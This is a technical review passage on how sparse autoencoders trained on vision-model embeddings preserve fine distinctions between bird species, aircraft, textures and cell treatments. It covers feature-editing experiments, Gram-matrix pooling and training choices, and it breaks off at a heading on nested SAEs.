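Features for fine distinctions may be among the less stable ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction, while unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in text. A small mark on a few bird species is also rare and contributes little to reconstruction. Rarity only partly explains instability, though. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, how often a feature was active predicted its stability with an AUC of only 0.61, while a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood was reached at least 0.81 on its own. Crowding could matter for features as close together as those for the four gulls.

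Unstable features can still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that groups of them occupy low-dimensional subspaces that reappear with other training seeds, even when the individual directions don't. For the gulls, one SAE might have a feature for each species, while another has one for pale backs and one for yellow legs. A classifier that uses several features could identify the species with either SAE, but a name that describes a feature in one might not describe any feature in the other.

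Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*. They describe a small, stable dictionary of concepts in embeddings shared by images and text. According to Li, the stable features were the most active ones in five SAEs trained on SigLIP embeddings. A feature for the beak of one woodpecker species would be active on few photographs in a general collection, so it probably wouldn't be one of the stable features.

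## Does changing a sparse feature change which subclass the model predicts?

A feature can be active on one species without affecting the classifier's prediction. To test for an effect, researchers change the feature's value and classify the image again. In 2025, researchers at Ohio State University did this with photographs of birds, using an SAE trained on patch tokens from CLIP's second-to-last layer. Their classifier, a linear probe on CLIP's final [CLS] token, was 79.9% accurate on CUB-200.

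An edit takes five steps:

1. The SAE's encoder turns each patch token $x$ into a sparse code $z$.
2. The researcher changes one feature from $z_j$ to $z_j'$ and leaves the others alone.
3. The decoder turns the edited code into an edited reconstruction $\hat{x}'$.
4. The researcher adds the residual $x - \hat{x}$.
5. The edited tokens pass through CLIP's last layer, where the [CLS] token draws information from them, and the probe classifies the [CLS] token.

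Since the decoder is linear, the first four steps simplify to

$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (z_j' - z_j)\,d_j$$

so the edit moves the token along the feature's decoder direction $d_j$ and changes nothing else.

To find a feature worth editing, a user selects a few patches, such as those on a Blue Jay's wing. An interface then lists the features that are most active there, together with other images that activate them. One of the Blue Jay's features seemed to stand for blue feathers, and reducing it changed the prediction to Clark's Nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. The researchers give three more examples:

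| Bird in the photograph | Feature reduced | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Jay | Blue feathers | Clark's Nutcracker |
| Tropical Kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray Kingbird |
| Canada Warbler | Black necklace on the chest | Wilson's Warbler |
| Purple Finch | Red feathers | Field Sparrow |

The kingbirds and the warblers are the most relevant pairs because the two species in each pair belong to the same genus. The new predictions also make sense, since the Gray Kingbird has a grey chest and Wilson's Warbler has no necklace. With 200 possible species, an edit that only damaged the embedding would rarely change the prediction to a close relative with suitable markings.

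But the researchers picked these examples by hand and don't report how often such edits work. The interface also lets users choose the strength of an edit and push a feature below zero, which no real photograph does. If we ignore CLIP's last layer, an edit of size $t$ changes the prediction from species $a$ to species $b$ once

$$t\,(w_b - w_a)^\top d_j > m$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the probe's weights for the two species and $m$ is the original lead of $a$ over $b$. Almost any direction meets this condition for some species if the edit is large enough. A stricter test would use only values that the feature takes on real photographs and compare the result with equally large edits of other active features.

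### What adding the residual hides

Without the fourth step, the SAE's reconstruction errors would reach the classifier along with the edit, and either could change the prediction. Adding the residual cancels those errors, so any change in the prediction comes from the edit. If no feature is edited, the result is exactly the original token.

The disadvantage is that the classifier also gets whatever the sparse code left out. In the earlier toy SAE with $k = 2$, both beak features were inactive, so the difference between the Hairy and the Downy Woodpecker was entirely in the residual. A classifier that uses the beak would still identify both birds correctly after the residual is added.

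An edit can change the prediction as expected even when the SAE gives two species identical codes, as it does for the Hairy and Downy Woodpeckers. Raising the inactive "short beak" feature from 0 to 0.8 lowers the last entry of the Hairy's embedding from 1.4 to 0.6, which is the Downy's value, and the prediction changes. This shows that the decoder has a direction for beak length, but the encoder may never use it. The Blue Jay example is better in this respect because a feature must already be active before it can be reduced towards zero.

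The residual can also make an edit fail. If an SAE reconstructs only half of a mark, setting the feature to zero leaves the other half in the residual, and the prediction may stay the same even though the classifier depends on the mark. To test whether the code alone contains the difference between species, researchers have to classify the reconstruction without the residual.

### Influence without a single meaning

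What an edit does also depends on how the SAE divides a general class into subclasses. In the earlier Herring Gull example, if the SAE has a "gull" feature and a separate "Herring mark", setting the mark to zero leaves a gull of no particular species. Adding the same amount of "Western mark" then makes it a Western Gull. If the SAE instead has one feature for each species, setting "Herring Gull" to zero also removes what all gulls share, and the model may predict something that isn't a gull. Both edits change the prediction, but only the first isolates the difference between the species.

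If editing a feature changes the prediction, then the edited direction influences this classifier on this photograph, but the feature may still have more than one meaning. For example, the direction for "yellow feathers" could also partly encode the Tropical Kingbird's bill, and either part could have changed the prediction.

Other features may also distinguish the same subclasses. For example, editing a Blue Jay's "blue feathers" feature leaves its crest intact. A probe trained after removing "blue feathers" from every photograph could learn to use the crest, so its accuracy would show how well the subclasses can still be told apart.

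For the same reason, an edit with no visible effect is weak evidence that the edited feature is irrelevant. In the earlier example with 25 equally informative features, replacing one of them with its average value lowers the combined d′ from 5 to only 4.9 and raises the error rate from 0.6% to 0.7%.

### Removing the most common features of a class

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, removed many features at once. Their SAE, PatchSAE, has 49,152 features and works on all the tokens from the second-to-last layer of CLIP. For each class, they ranked the features by how many patches activated them across the training images. They then removed either the class's top $k$ features or all the others, and had CLIP classify the image using the class names.

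On ImageNet, CLIP scored 68.25% with its original tokens, 64.82% with all the SAE's features and 0.1% with none, which is chance for 1,000 classes. The 3.4-point drop means at least part of the residual was missing, since adding all of it would have restored the original accuracy. This makes the experiment a more direct test of the sparse code than the bird edits. Removing a class's top features had a large effect, but removing random features had almost none until Lim and colleagues removed a great many.

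The comparison with random features means little, however. On average, about 149 features, or 0.3% of the total, were active on a token. Among 100 randomly chosen features, usually none is active on a given token, so removing them changes almost nothing.

Lim and colleagues also removed the features that were most common across the whole dataset, which is a better comparison because these features are active. This also had little effect on ImageNet, so the prediction does seem to depend mostly on features that are common within a class. But these features needn't separate similar classes, since a general dog feature is common within every breed and rare across ImageNet as a whole.

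They repeated the test on ten other datasets, including car models, aircraft variants, flowers and pet breeds, but published the results only as curves. The ranking is poorly suited to such classes because it places features higher when they cover more patches. A feature for a woodpecker's beak would rank far below features for plumage, bark or sky.

PatchSAE also gives evidence about what else determines the predicted subclass. Lim and colleagues compared CLIP with MaPLe, which adapts CLIP to a dataset by adding trainable tokens to both encoders while leaving the original weights unchanged. The table covers the half of each dataset's classes that MaPLe was trained on. "Kept" is the average number of top features per class that were highly active both before and after adaptation, "lost" is the average number that were highly active only before, and "gained" is the average number that were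 highly active only after.

| Dataset | CLIP | MaPLe | Kept | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 21.7% | 31.2% | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Oxford Pets | 85.4% | 92.0% | 11.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Stanford Cars | 53.5% | 56.2% | 11.18 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Accuracy on flowers rose by almost 32 points while the top features stayed practically the same. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mainly changes how the model connects existing features to classes. This agrees with the finding that CLIP's text vectors often classify images poorly even when the image embeddings separate the classes. But the counts can't rule out changes in features for small marks, because those features would rarely be among the top ones.

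### Blurring the landing gear or zeroing its feature

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, the aircraft study with the very accurate reconstruction, compares changes to features with changes to the image. Its classifier, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny, identified 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The families are somewhat broader than the 100 variants in FGVC-Aircraft. The SAE was trained on vectors from the network's last stage, which produces one vector for each location in a 7 × 7 grid over the image.

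The study picked eight features by hand, including features for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each one, it took the 50 locations in the test images where the feature was most active. It then either blurred that part of the image or set the feature to zero. The effect on the logit, the classifier's raw score for the correct family, and on the prediction was as follows:

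| Change | Average drop in the correct family's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the selected location | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random location | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 × 3 locations around the selected one | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 × 3 locations around a random one | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Zero the feature at the selected location | 0.007 | 0% |
| Zero the feature at all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0% |

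The features therefore mark parts of the image that affect the classifier's predictions, but removing any single feature has little effect. The 50 locations where one feature was strongest were all on Boeing 737s, mostly on the rear landing gear. Zeroing this feature everywhere lowered the logit by only 0.073 and changed no predictions, so a feature can look perfectly specific to a class and still have almost no influence. Another feature responded to the fairings under the wing flaps. Blurring the surrounding region changed 54% of the predictions, the most for any of the eight features, but zeroing the feature lowered the logit by 0.012, the least for any of them.

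Blurring removes much more than one feature. A 3 × 3 region covers up to 18% of the grid, and the blur affects every feature that depends on that region. Random regions may also contain more sky and less aircraft than the selected ones, which would exaggerate the difference between blurring selected and random regions.

The small effect of zeroing could have two causes. Aircraft recognition may depend on many cues at once, which is the study's explanation. Alternatively, the SAE may have spread each cue over many features. The study doesn't report how many features were active at a location, and such an accurate SAE may well use a large number. Zeroing groups of related features, which the study suggests as a next step, would help distinguish these explanations.

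It also measured the effects of zeroing against the SAE's reconstruction, without adding the residual, so a copy of the landing gear in the residual can't explain the result. But the test covers eight hand-picked features from one SAE and one network, which is too few to estimate how often a single feature matters.

### Turning edited features into pictures

Even if an edit changes the prediction, the new class name doesn't show which visual property caused the change. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that are active on nearly the same images and regions. One represents whether a pattern is present, and the other how dense it is. The images that activate the features most strongly can't show which is which, and editing either one might change the prediction to the same species.

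Their method, RecSAEI, turns the edited embeddings back into an image. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features, about 32 of them active per token, on patch tokens from the second-to-last layer of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. To edit a feature, they multiply its value by a factor between 0 and 4 and keep the residual, as in the bird experiment. They edit only the patches that account for 80% of the feature's total activation. The tokens then pass through the encoder's last layer, and a separate network trained to generate images from patch embeddings produces the image.

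In one example, a feature seemed to respond to pale tail feathers, based on the images that activated it most and least, but it might also have responded to the tail's pose or to birds in flight. When Gu and colleagues increased the feature, the tail in the picture turned white.

To test whether such pictures improve explanations in general, they used GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, as an evaluator. They gave it an explanation of a feature and two new photographs, and asked it to pick the one with the higher activation. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The two photographs had very similar embeddings, but the feature was at least about seven times as strong in one as in the other. Each result in the table comes from 1,000 features with five pairs of photographs each. "Top" and "bottom" images have the highest and lowest activations, and "edited" images are the top images with the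 feature reduced and increased.

| Dataset and encoder | Text | Top | Top and edited | Top and bottom | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8% | 66.3% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| CUB-200, DINOv3 | 59.0% | 64.3% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| CUB-200, SigLIP 2 | 59.1% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Stanford Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5% | 67.4% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
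| Stanford Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

The usual way to interpret a feature is to look at its top images, but this worked considerably less well on birds and cars than on ImageNet. The 66.3% on NABirds is equivalent to always choosing correctly on about a third of the pairs and guessing on the rest. On ImageNet with the same encoder, the equivalent share is about half. The features for birds and cars aren't necessarily less meaningful, because the choice is harder when two similar photographs come from a set of birds and differ in fewer ways than two from ImageNet.

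Adding edited images to the top and bottom ones raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight settings and lowered it by 0.7 points in the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3. The bottom images, which need no edits, contributed much more. The choice of features also seems to matter more than the edits do. In two smaller experiments on NABirds with DINOv3, each with 200 features, the evaluator scored 70.6% and 63.4% from top images alone.

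The scores depend on the evaluator's visual ability as well as on the explanations. If GPT-5.6-Terra can't distinguish two wing patterns, it will fail even with a perfect explanation, and a birder might do better. Gu and colleagues chose this test because automatic measures didn't distinguish between the explanations. For example, the CLIP similarity between a description and the image stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 regardless of which images the description was based on.

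Short descriptions of the features captured less than the images did. In one of the smaller experiments, GPT-5.6-Terra described each feature in one sentence and made its choice from that sentence. Adding edited images to the top and bottom ones raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9% when the evaluator saw the images, but accuracy stayed at about 67% when it had only the sentence. Some features may therefore respond to a consistent visual property that a short description doesn't capture.

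### How reliably do the edits work?

Gu and colleagues also passed the edited pictures through the encoder and the SAE again to see whether the feature had changed as intended. The change was in the right direction 64.4% of the time for single patch features and 87.0% of the time for features of the [CLS] token. An edit with random effects would score at most 50%, because the measure counts no change as a failure.

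The two results come from different kinds of edits. The network that generates the pictures uses only patch embeddings, so Gu and colleagues couldn't edit a [CLS] feature directly. Instead, they found the patch features that influence it. If $g_p$ is the gradient of the [CLS] feature with respect to patch token $p$, patch feature $k$ gets the score

$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \left| z_{p,k}\; g_p^\top d_k \right|$$

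which is high if the feature is active in the image and its decoder direction affects the target. They then combined the directions of the highest-scoring features into a single edit. A combination chosen for its effect on the target should work better than an edit to one feature.

It mattered whether the edited features were active. When features were ranked only by their effect on the target, 96% of the top 128 were inactive in the selected patches, and strong edits worked less well. Like "short beak" in the toy example, these inactive features have a suitable direction, but the image's own code doesn't use them.

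Some failures may come from generating the picture rather than from the features. With a strong edit that combined 256 patch features, the target rose by 99.8 inside the encoder but by only 33.9 when the generated picture went back through the encoder. The image generator can also add changes that the feature doesn't represent, because it learned from real photographs. If white tails usually appear on flying birds, then when making a tail white it might draw spread wings too, even if the feature represents only the colour.

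None of these tests measured whether the predicted species changes, but they suggest why editing one patch feature may not be enough to change it. On NABirds, edits of [CLS] features became more selective than following the plain gradient only when they combined more than 32 patch features, and the effect levelled off at about 128. In one edit, a bird's neck changed from brown to grey with black spots. The same patch feature scored highest in all three [CLS] features that Gu and colleagues broke down in detail, and it was most active on the background.

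## Are differences between textures preserved?

Two textures differ in how small patterns repeat and combine across the image. Covering one patch of a striped fabric hides almost nothing because the stripes continue everywhere else, whereas covering the beak in a photograph can hide what separates a Downy from a Hairy Woodpecker. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) traces this view of texture to the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who described textures as families of patterns that share certain local regularities and conjectured that simple statistics could model them.

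Averaging over many patches can make a weak difference between textures easy to detect. Suppose a feature separates two textures with a d′ of only 0.3 on a single patch, which means an error rate of 44%. If 196 patches vary independently, averaging over them multiplies d′ by √196 = 14, to 4.2, and the error rate falls to 1.8%. If an SAE kept the feature on only 49 of the patches, the average over those would still have a d′ of 2.1. The gain is smaller in real photographs, where neighbouring patches resemble each other, and there is no gain if the SAE drops the feature on every patch.

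### Averages and joint activity

Two different textures can have the same average SAE feature values. Suppose half of the patches in texture A contain a stripe with a dot on it and the rest are blank, while in texture B half contain only a stripe and half contain only a dot. If an SAE has a "stripe" feature and a "dot" feature, each with value 1 where its pattern is present and 0 elsewhere, both features average 0.5 in both textures. However, they are active together on half of A's patches and on none of B's.

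A Gram matrix records this joint activity. For $N$ patches, with $z_{p,i}$ the value of feature $i$ on patch $p$, its entries are

$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} z_{p,i}\,z_{p,j}$$

which gives

$$G_A = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_B = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Researchers have several ways to pool the patch codes into one description of the image:

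| Pooling | Texture A | Texture B | Keeps the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each feature | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | No |
| Maximum of each feature | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | No |
| Average number of active features | 1 | 1 | No |
| Average product of the two features | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| All patch codes in order | Differs from image to image | Differs from image to image | Yes, but a linear probe can't read it reliably |

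A linear probe has trouble separating the two textures using the complete list of patch codes, because the patterns can appear anywhere and every entry therefore has the same average in both textures.

Averaging the embeddings instead of the codes doesn't distinguish the textures either, because the average reconstruction is the decoded average code, which is the same for A and B. With the offset subtracted, the Gram matrix of the reconstructions is $W_{\text{dec}}\,G\,W_{\text{dec}}^\top$, which does differ between the textures.

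An average can separate A from B if the encoder or the SAE detects the combination of stripe and dot before the averaging. Composition, where an SAE merges properties that vary independently into one feature, is useful here. If the SAE has a third feature for "stripe with a dot", only that feature is active in A and only the other two are active in B, so the average codes differ. The encoder can also detect the combination before the SAE does, since its layers may already represent dotted stripes as a direction in the patch tokens.

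TopK can also make the averages differ in a misleading way. Suppose the dots are slightly weaker than the stripes and TopK keeps at most one of the two features per patch. The average code of A is then (0.5, 0), while B's still includes both features. A classifier could separate the textures perfectly, but a reader of the code would wrongly conclude that A has no dots.

A Gram matrix of 24,576 sparse features has about 302 million distinct entries, and the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) has only 5,640 images, so a researcher would have to select features first. Selecting 100 features would reduce the matrix to 5,050 distinct entries. A Gram matrix also ignores where the patches are. If the only features are "black patch" and "white patch", a chessboard has the same matrix as an image with a black half and a white half.

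### Convolutional networks, transformers and people

De Paolis and colleagues compared how four networks and 51 people represent textures. One network, VGG-19, is convolutional, which means that it builds up its description from small neighbourhoods. The others are transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, which learned to predict the next pixel of an image. For every photograph in DTD, the researchers generated three synthetic versions:

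| Algorithm | What it matches in the photograph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Victor and Conte | One statistic of blocks of 2 × 2 pixels | Coarse black-and-white pattern |
| Portilla and Simoncelli | Statistics of a wavelet decomposition, which splits an image by scale and orientation | Greyscale texture |
| Gatys | Gram matrices from five layers of VGG-19 | Realistic colour texture |

The study compared two sets of embeddings by taking each image's nearest neighbour in one set and looking up that neighbour's rank in the other. Its measure, information imbalance, is the average rank multiplied by $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of images. The imbalance is close to 0 if the neighbours agree and about 1 if they are unrelated.

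In CLIP, the imbalance between the photographs and the two more realistic synthetic versions was at most 0.1, and DINOv2 and iGPT showed the same pattern. This is close agreement for broad types of texture, but fine differences could still be lost. With 5,640 images, an imbalance of 0.1 corresponds to an average rank of 282, more than twice the 120 images for each of DTD's 47 words.

For VGG-19, the imbalance between any two versions was about 0.9. De Paolis and colleagues attribute the contrast with the transformers to architecture, but pooling could also explain it. They describe averaging the transformers' tokens over the image and mention no such step for VGG-19. If they kept VGG-19's activations separate for each position, a synthetic texture with the right statistics in different places would appear unrelated to its source. Otherwise, the high imbalance between photographs and the Gatys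 textures would be odd, because those textures match the photographs' Gram matrices in VGG-19 itself. The networks' training data also differ.

Participants saw three textures for 200 milliseconds and chose the odd one out. All three belonged to the same DTD category, but one was of a different type, such as a photograph among two synthetic textures. Across pairs of types, participants' accuracy correlated with the networks' information imbalance at 0.96 for CLIP and DINOv2, 0.94 for iGPT and 0.66 for VGG-19. Each correlation is based on only six pairs, so the gap between VGG-19 and the transformers could be due to chance. The task also didn't test whether people or networks can tell similar texture categories apart.

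Linear probes test this more directly. For each network, de Paolis and colleagues trained probes on an early, a middle and a deep layer to predict the 47 DTD words, using 80% of the images for training. Accuracy was highest in the deep layer for VGG-19, CLIP and DINOv2, and in the middle layer for iGPT. For the transformers, the probes took the average of the patch tokens as input. This average would lose the difference between textures A and B if each token described only its own patch. The better results in deeper layers are consistent with tokens coming to represent combinations of patterns, but deeper layers also represent the objects that have the texture.

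Probes trained on the photographs failed on the synthetic versions. De Paolis and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier can't capture the relationship between the types of image, whereas information imbalance can because it is nonlinear. A simpler explanation may be that removing colour adds the same vector $s$ to every embedding. Nearest neighbours within the greyscale set would then stay the same, so the imbalance wouldn't change. But the probe's score for class $c$ would change by $w_c^\top s$, which could give one class the highest score for almost every image. Subtracting each set's own mean before applying the probe would test this explanation.

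### From curve detectors to cells

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained some of the first SAEs for vision on five early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014, and studied features for the small patterns that make up textures. Earlier researchers had found neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations, but had found none for the orientations in between. Gorton's SAE had features for some of the missing orientations. It also separated a texture distinction that a single neuron had blurred. The neuron responded to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, and the SAE split it into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

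Another neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE replaced it mainly with one feature for each orientation and a third for both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger. Gorton says these are selected examples, and she didn't measure how well the features classify textures. She trained some of the SAEs on only one branch of a layer, and later found that many features are spread over several branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and reports examples of features spread over several layers.

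Microscope images of cells provide better measurements. They resemble textures in that many similar cells fill the image, and a treatment may slightly change the shape or density of most of them. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues, 2024) used a large transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of such images. The researchers averaged the 1,024 patch tokens of each image crop and trained sparse dictionaries on the averages, with 8,192 features and at most 100 active. They compared linear probes on the original averages with linear probes on the reconstructions. The accuracies below give every class equal weight.

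| What the probe predicts | Classes | Accuracy on original vectors | Guessing | Signal lost in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% | 4.3% | Almost none |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 87.8% | 0.4% | Almost none |
| Which gene was knocked out, for five genes with strong effects | 5 | 94.6% | 20% | Almost none |
| Which gene was partly silenced | 1,138 | 51.6% | 0.1% | A noticeable part |
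| Group of related genes | 39 | 32.1% | 2.6% | A noticeable part |

Donhauser and colleagues conclude that sparse features are clearly incomplete for subtle changes in cells. But the pattern doesn't prove that the dictionaries discard subtle differences in particular. Halving every d′ would also reduce accuracy more for classes that already overlap, as it did for the lookalike species in the earlier example. The comparison also doesn't measure anything lost by averaging the patches, because both probes start from averages.

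How the researchers prepared the vectors mattered more than how many features were active. They rescaled the vectors so that untreated cells had a variance of 1 in every direction, a step called whitening. Before the final rescaling of each vector to length 1, the squared error becomes

$$(x-\hat{x})^\top\,\Sigma_0^{-1}\,(x-\hat{x})$$

where $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance of the untreated cells. If treated cells vary in the same way, the distance between the treated and untreated means is then the largest d′ that a linear rule can reach. In the example with woodpeckers, a brightness difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 would shrink to 0.5, and a beak difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 would grow to 5. The loss would then give the beak far more weight than the brightness. Without whitening, probe accuracy on the reconstructions dropped clearly.

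With whitening, a TopK SAE and the researchers' own method, a form of matching pursuit, preserved about the same probe accuracy, although matching pursuit reconstructed the vectors much more accurately. Near the end of training, 8,026 of the TopK SAE's 8,192 features were almost never active, compared with 341 for matching pursuit. With only 166 working features and up to 100 active at once, the TopK SAE is close to an ordinary projection onto 166 directions. Its probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that separate features represent separate changes in the cells.

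Single features distinguished the classes much less well than the probes did. Donhauser and colleagues measured selectivity, which is how often a feature is active on one class minus how often it is active on the others. More than 100 features reached at least 0.1 for some group of related genes. A classifier that only checks whether a feature is active has a balanced accuracy of $(1 + \text{selectivity})/2$, so a selectivity of 0.1 means 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. For many gene treatments, the best features of the matching-pursuit dictionary were almost as selective as the best of 964 expert-designed measurements for cell images. The low scores may therefore partly reflect how subtly the treatments change the cells.

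One feature, for genes that help cells stick together, was useful for single cells as well as for classifying whole images. In five images, an expert marked 31 cells that the treatment seemed to have missed, and the feature's direction had low similarity to the patches of 27 of them. A direction learned from averages can therefore still help to locate the cells that changed.

### Sparse codes on the Describable Textures Dataset

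Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant result on DTD in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*. They trained several types of SAE on tokens from CLIP's second-to-last layer for ImageNet images. They repeated the PatchSAE test from *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, which keeps only a class's most common features. With 10 or 50 features per class, SAEs scored higher on DTD than CLIP did with its original embeddings. Wang and colleagues think the selected features remove noise.

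The selection may also reveal the correct label. If a test image keeps the features of its true class, a photograph of a dotted fabric keeps "dot" and loses most features that could make it look striped. That alone could raise accuracy above CLIP's. It would also explain why accuracy fell on several datasets when Wang and colleagues kept all 49,152 features, since keeping every feature reveals nothing about the label.

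Olson and colleagues used a texture dataset only to measure reconstruction error on unfamiliar images, and didn't classify its textures. They did classify pencil sketches of ImageNet classes, which lack most natural texture and colour. Probes on DINOv2's sparse codes scored 63.4% and probes on its embeddings scored 62.2%, so the codes don't seem to rely more heavily on texture than the embeddings do. This result doesn't show how well the codes separate one texture from another.

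No published work appears to compare probes on embeddings with probes on sparse codes for DTD or any other set of texture classes. The training loss gives some reason to expect SAEs to preserve obvious textures. For an SAE trained on patch tokens, dropping a pattern that covers all 196 patches adds 196 times as much error as dropping an equally strong mark on one patch. The SAE should therefore preserve a stripe feature more often than a beak feature.

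An SAE is more likely to lose differences between textures that depend on which features occur together. If it independently keeps "stripe" and "dot" on 70% of the patches where each belongs, their averages fall to 70% of their true values, but their joint rate falls to 49% of its true value. For three features, the joint rate falls to 34%. A comparison of embeddings and sparse codes should therefore train probes on both the averages and the Gram matrices of each. DTD's labels would limit the comparison because words such as "lined" and "striped" overlap in meaning. Synthetic textures with known joint rates would avoid that problem.

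## Which training changes keep more fine detail?

If an SAE confuses Hairy and Downy Woodpeckers, a researcher can change the training images, the size of the SAE, the way its features depend on each other, or the loss. Some of these changes increase the penalty for leaving out the beak, while others only give the SAE more capacity to represent it. Few researchers have tested any of them on similar classes.

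| Change | What it alters | Main cost | Results on similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More images of the similar classes | How much the difference counts in the average loss | Collecting images | Higher accuracy on birds and aircraft than with a mixed training set |
| Larger dictionary | How many directions the SAE can learn | Unused features, and features that don't reappear after retraining | None that isolate dictionary size |
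| Larger k | Room for weak features | Longer codes | Bird accuracy at k = 64 and 256, but with different encoders |
| Nested SAE | Which features have to work without the others | Several reconstructions per training step | General agreement with the tree of life, but no accuracy for pairs of species |
| Tree-structured SAE | Which features may be active together | Many unused features | None, since the tests used text |
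| Retrieval training | Rewards codes that match related items | Matched pairs of items | Clothing search |
| Concept list | Ties some features to chosen words | A word list and a model to score it | None |
| Sparse training of CLIP | The encoder itself | Training a new encoder | Accuracy on cars, aircraft and pets |

### Training data, dictionary size and k

An SAE's loss is an average over images, so adding more images from the same mixture doesn't increase a distinction's effect on the loss, but changing the mixture can. In the earlier example, dropping the beak raises the loss a hundred times as much when the two woodpeckers make up all of the images as when they make up 1%, though pose and background can still contribute far more. The shared SAE that failed on birds was trained on few bird images, so a better mixture would probably have helped it with birds in general, but it might not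 have helped with beaks.

The type of training data matters too. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) trained SAEs of the same design on CLIP's embeddings of either images or captions. On ImageNet photographs, FVU was 0.002 for the image-trained SAE and 0.015 for the caption-trained one. The extra 0.013 is enough to include four directions as large as the beak's, and the beak's could be one of them because captions rarely mention beaks.

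A larger dictionary could give each species its own direction, though it may first split species by pose, as in the gull example. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet. They labelled the features with CLIP-Dissect, a tool that finds the concept whose CLIP scores best follow a feature's activations. The labels covered 96.3% of a list of 1,197 common visual concepts, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of two longer lists of concepts related to ImageNet.

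These figures may understate what the SAE represents, because CLIP-Dissect assigns only one concept to each feature. "Hooked beak" can seem missing when "curved beak" fits the same feature slightly better. Even so, having eight times more features than concepts didn't guarantee a feature for each concept.

Raising $k$ helps weak features more directly. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared several settings for SAEs with 6,144 features, trained on 768-dimensional CLIP embeddings of web images. After training, they removed the TopK limit and kept every positive feature, so the TopK codes in the table have more than $k$ active features. "Same prediction" is the share of ImageNet photographs that a linear probe assigned to the same class before and after reconstruction.

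| SAE | Active features, approximately | FVU | Same prediction | Features never active in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 64 | 307 | 0.172 | 93.0% | 335 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 614 | 0.011 | 98.7% | 296 |
| BatchTopK, k = 256 | 725 | 0.010 | 98.8% | 919 |
| ReLU, strong penalty | 492 | 0.185 | 97.7% | 0 |
| ReLU, weak penalty | 2,157 | 0.004 | 99.4% | 0 |
| Nested, more weight on short codes | 1,051 | 0.007 | 98.7% | 4 |
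| Nested, equal weights | 1,548 | 0.002 | 99.5% | 22 |

Raising $k$ from 64 to 256 cut the share of changed predictions from 7.0% to 1.3%. Most of ImageNet's classes are easy to tell apart, so the rate among similar classes could be much higher. If all the changed predictions were on photographs of the 118 dog breeds, 1.3% overall would be about 11% of the dog photographs.

The ReLU SAE with the strong penalty had a higher FVU than the TopK SAE with $k = 64$, but it changed only a third as many predictions. Its penalty shrinks active features, and fairly even shrinkage does little harm to classification.

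A fixed $k$ also treats a bird against the sky like a bird among leaves. Wang and colleagues avoid this with sparsemax, which finds a threshold $\tau$ for each input so that the active values add up to 1:

$$z_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\, 0), \qquad \sum_j z_j = 1$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of feature $j$. The code is longer when several scores are similar than when one dominates. The rule always drops a feature whose score is 1 or more below the highest. With the toy woodpecker's scores of 2.0 for plumage, 1.0 for the trunk and 0.4 for the beak, only plumage would remain. The network can learn to put its scores closer together, but a weak mark can still be dropped when one feature dominates the image.

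### Nested SAEs

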